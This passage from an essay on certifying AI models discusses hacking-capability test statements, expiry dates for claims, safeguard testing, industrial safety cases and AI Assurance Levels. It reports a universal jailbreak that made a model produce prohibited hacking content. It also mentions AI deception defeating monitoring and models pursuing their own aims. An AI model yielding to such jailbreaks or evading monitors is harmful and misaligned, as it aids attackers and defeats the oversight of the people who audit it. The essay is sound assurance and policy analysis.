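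| At 95% confidence, an attacker who made ten such attempts on a target from the pool would succeed no more than 7% of the time. | This follows from the 40 clean trials. It doesn't cover someone who can afford 1,000 attempts, or targets unlike those in the pool. |
| The result applies to attackers with little hacking skill who rely on the model, and not to expert teams or governments. | The model completed 40% of the steps, and an expert might be able to supply the rest. |
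| Evaluator Y did not fine-tune the model, run several copies together or add live defenders, because it had only four weeks. | Fine-tuning or teamwork might have raised the scores, while defenders might have lowered them. |
| The developer gave free access and could correct factual errors, but could not block this statement. | Readers know that the developer could not suppress an unfavourable result. |
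| This statement expires on 30 June 2027. It lapses sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or releases its weights, or if anyone completes a task from the pool within the same budget. | Each of these events would remove part of the evidence for the statement. The date allows for improvements that nobody reports. |

A developer could act on this. The test is fairly good evidence that an amateur with a modest budget would make little progress attacking similar networks, and the rising scores are a good reason to keep the safeguards on.

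The three-month limit is a judgement. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends. These figures compare successive models, so they don't measure how quickly people will find better ways to use Model X. But when expectations change this fast, a certificate that lasts a year would be hard to defend.

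### Claims about safeguards

One working attack is enough to refute a claim that a model's safeguards are robust. The most serious kind of attack is a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI, expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, even when the model worked as an agent over many turns. After that, nobody could truthfully have certified the tested safeguards as robust against experts.

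Testers who find no universal jailbreak can report only how hard they looked. They might write, for example, that six experienced people, paid for each success, spent 300 hours on the released version without finding one. Since the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, readers should probably assume that one exists and treat the 300 hours as a rough guide to how much effort it would take to find.

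The effort needed to bypass safeguards can still matter. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could use it to estimate risk. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time. The developer adds time for obstacles it has tested separately, such as opening a new account after a ban, and then estimates how many amateurs would give up.

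As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 amateurs want to carry out an attack. Sixty of them would give up after 5 weeks, 30 after 10 weeks and 10 after 20 weeks. If the attack takes 8 weeks with an unprotected model, 40 of them could finish it. If the safeguards add 7 weeks, only the 10 most patient could. But if someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy, the extra 7 weeks disappear and the number returns to 40.

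The full method uses smooth curves and subtracts the risk that would exist if the developer had never released the model. Some of its inputs come from expert surveys, so the final number may look more precise than it is. The number also covers only an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The testers must be more competent on average than this attacker, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed.

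Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do. It also recommends separating the testers from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. OpenAI warns of the opposite error, that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe an attack would be. Both concerns are reasonable, and a statement that specifies the attacker lets readers check for either mistake. Google DeepMind acknowledged that relating the difficulty of an attack to the overall risk needed more research.

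Claims about safeguards also need short expiry dates. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer forecast the risk one month ahead and keep paying people to look for weaknesses after release. If the forecast approached the acceptable limit, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The month is a placeholder for however long the developer needs to notice a problem and respond. A certificate could likewise stay valid only while the search for weaknesses continues.

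### Where a test fits in a safety case

Neither a capability test nor a safeguard test can show by itself that releasing Model X is acceptable. The developer needs a broader argument, like the safety cases that several hazardous industries already require. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

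Disasters later spread the idea to other industries, as Wilkinson (2002) recounts in *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?*. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Government advisers then proposed a strategy for major hazards that influenced European law after another chemical disaster, at Seveso in Italy. In 1988, 167 men died in the Piper Alpha disaster on an oil platform in the North Sea. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, according to Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*

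The operator writes the safety case because it knows the installation best. An independent regulator then challenges it and can stop the operation if the case is seriously deficient. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, thought the main benefit came from preparing the case. While preparing one, the operator of a 1970s oil platform discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes.

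A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. In the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues, the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk is near the top and individual test results are at the bottom. Evaluator Y's statement would go at the bottom, as evidence that Model X failed certain tasks. Outsiders can also support the levels in between by checking the list of threats, validating the tasks and pass marks, or reading transcripts to see whether the testers tried hard enough. The developer would still have to defend the other premises of the inability argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation advises that a key safety claim usually needs several types of evidence, so one outside test would rarely be enough.

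Safety cases are also harder to write for AI than for a power station. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and predictable parts, which AI models lack. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend updating the safety case after each round of testing and having government bodies or accredited third parties check it.

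Feakins and colleagues think most proposals for AI safety cases start too late. The typical argument is that a finished model is safe to release because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation during training would partly answer it. But AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about which design decisions will prevent a failure, so for now they have to rely more on testing.

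A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 servicemen died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe. Consultants who had never examined the type of aircraft sometimes wrote them. The Nimrod's safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. Adding an outside test to such a document could easily make it look more rigorous without making anyone safer.

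### AI Assurance Levels

Anyone relying on a certificate also needs to know how much of it depends on the developer's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors get | Time and cost | Intended confidence | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, control over its filters and some internal information | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests and documents revealed no glaring problems in one system | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company hides |
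| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper access to models, internal records and interviews across the company | At least several months, $1 million or more | The company ran the tests it described, and the model it released is the one the auditors examined | Problems outside their sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years, several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true, and no major training run is secret | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
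| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by independent teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year if investment began soon.

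Like the Common Criteria's levels, these levels measure confidence in a conclusion, not the safety of a product. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Evaluator Y's work would be roughly AAL-1. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is harder to place because it used the interviews and internal records expected at AAL-2 but did not involve access to the unreleased models.

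Higher levels cover more of the company, which matters because a careful audit of a company's best-known product can miss a riskier model that staff use internally. They also make deception harder, but they can't make up for tests that measure the wrong thing. If nobody knows how well a virology exam predicts success in a laboratory, auditors with full access could confirm that the company ran the exam honestly and still not know how dangerous the model is.

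### Should anyone certify AI models yet?

Brundage and colleagues see outside audits as the best route to justified confidence. They argue that publishing everything would not work, because some details should remain confidential and many require expert judgement. They also want an official body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious violations, modelled on the board that the United States set up to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body could supply the formal authority that AI evaluators now lack. It might also have to help auditors take on the riskiest models, which they could otherwise avoid for fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

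Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can give governments shared evidence and indicate the latest point at which someone has to act. But they don't think evaluations can guarantee that AI is safe, or should be the main way to ensure it. Much of their criticism doesn't apply to a statement like Evaluator Y's, which sets no upper bound on the model's ability, and they have argued that evaluators should state and justify their assumptions. Their objection is much stronger if a government treats a collection of such statements as its main protection, particularly against a model that might pursue its own aims.

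Cotra thinks producing much more public evidence should come first and verifying companies' claims can come later. Cotra wants outsiders who investigate the risk of losing control of AI to work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses and looking for evidence for or against them. Publishing the evidence would let companies learn from each other's safety work, let independent scientists help set standards, and make it easier to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

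Cotra's order of priorities is convincing for loss of control, because a certificate would give false precision to a judgement experts can't yet make reliably. It is less convincing for a narrow hacking claim, which evaluators can already state and test. Even there, it would help if Evaluator Y published its harness, calculations and edited transcripts while keeping the tasks private. A second evaluator could then draw 40 new tasks from the pool and see whether Model X still fails.
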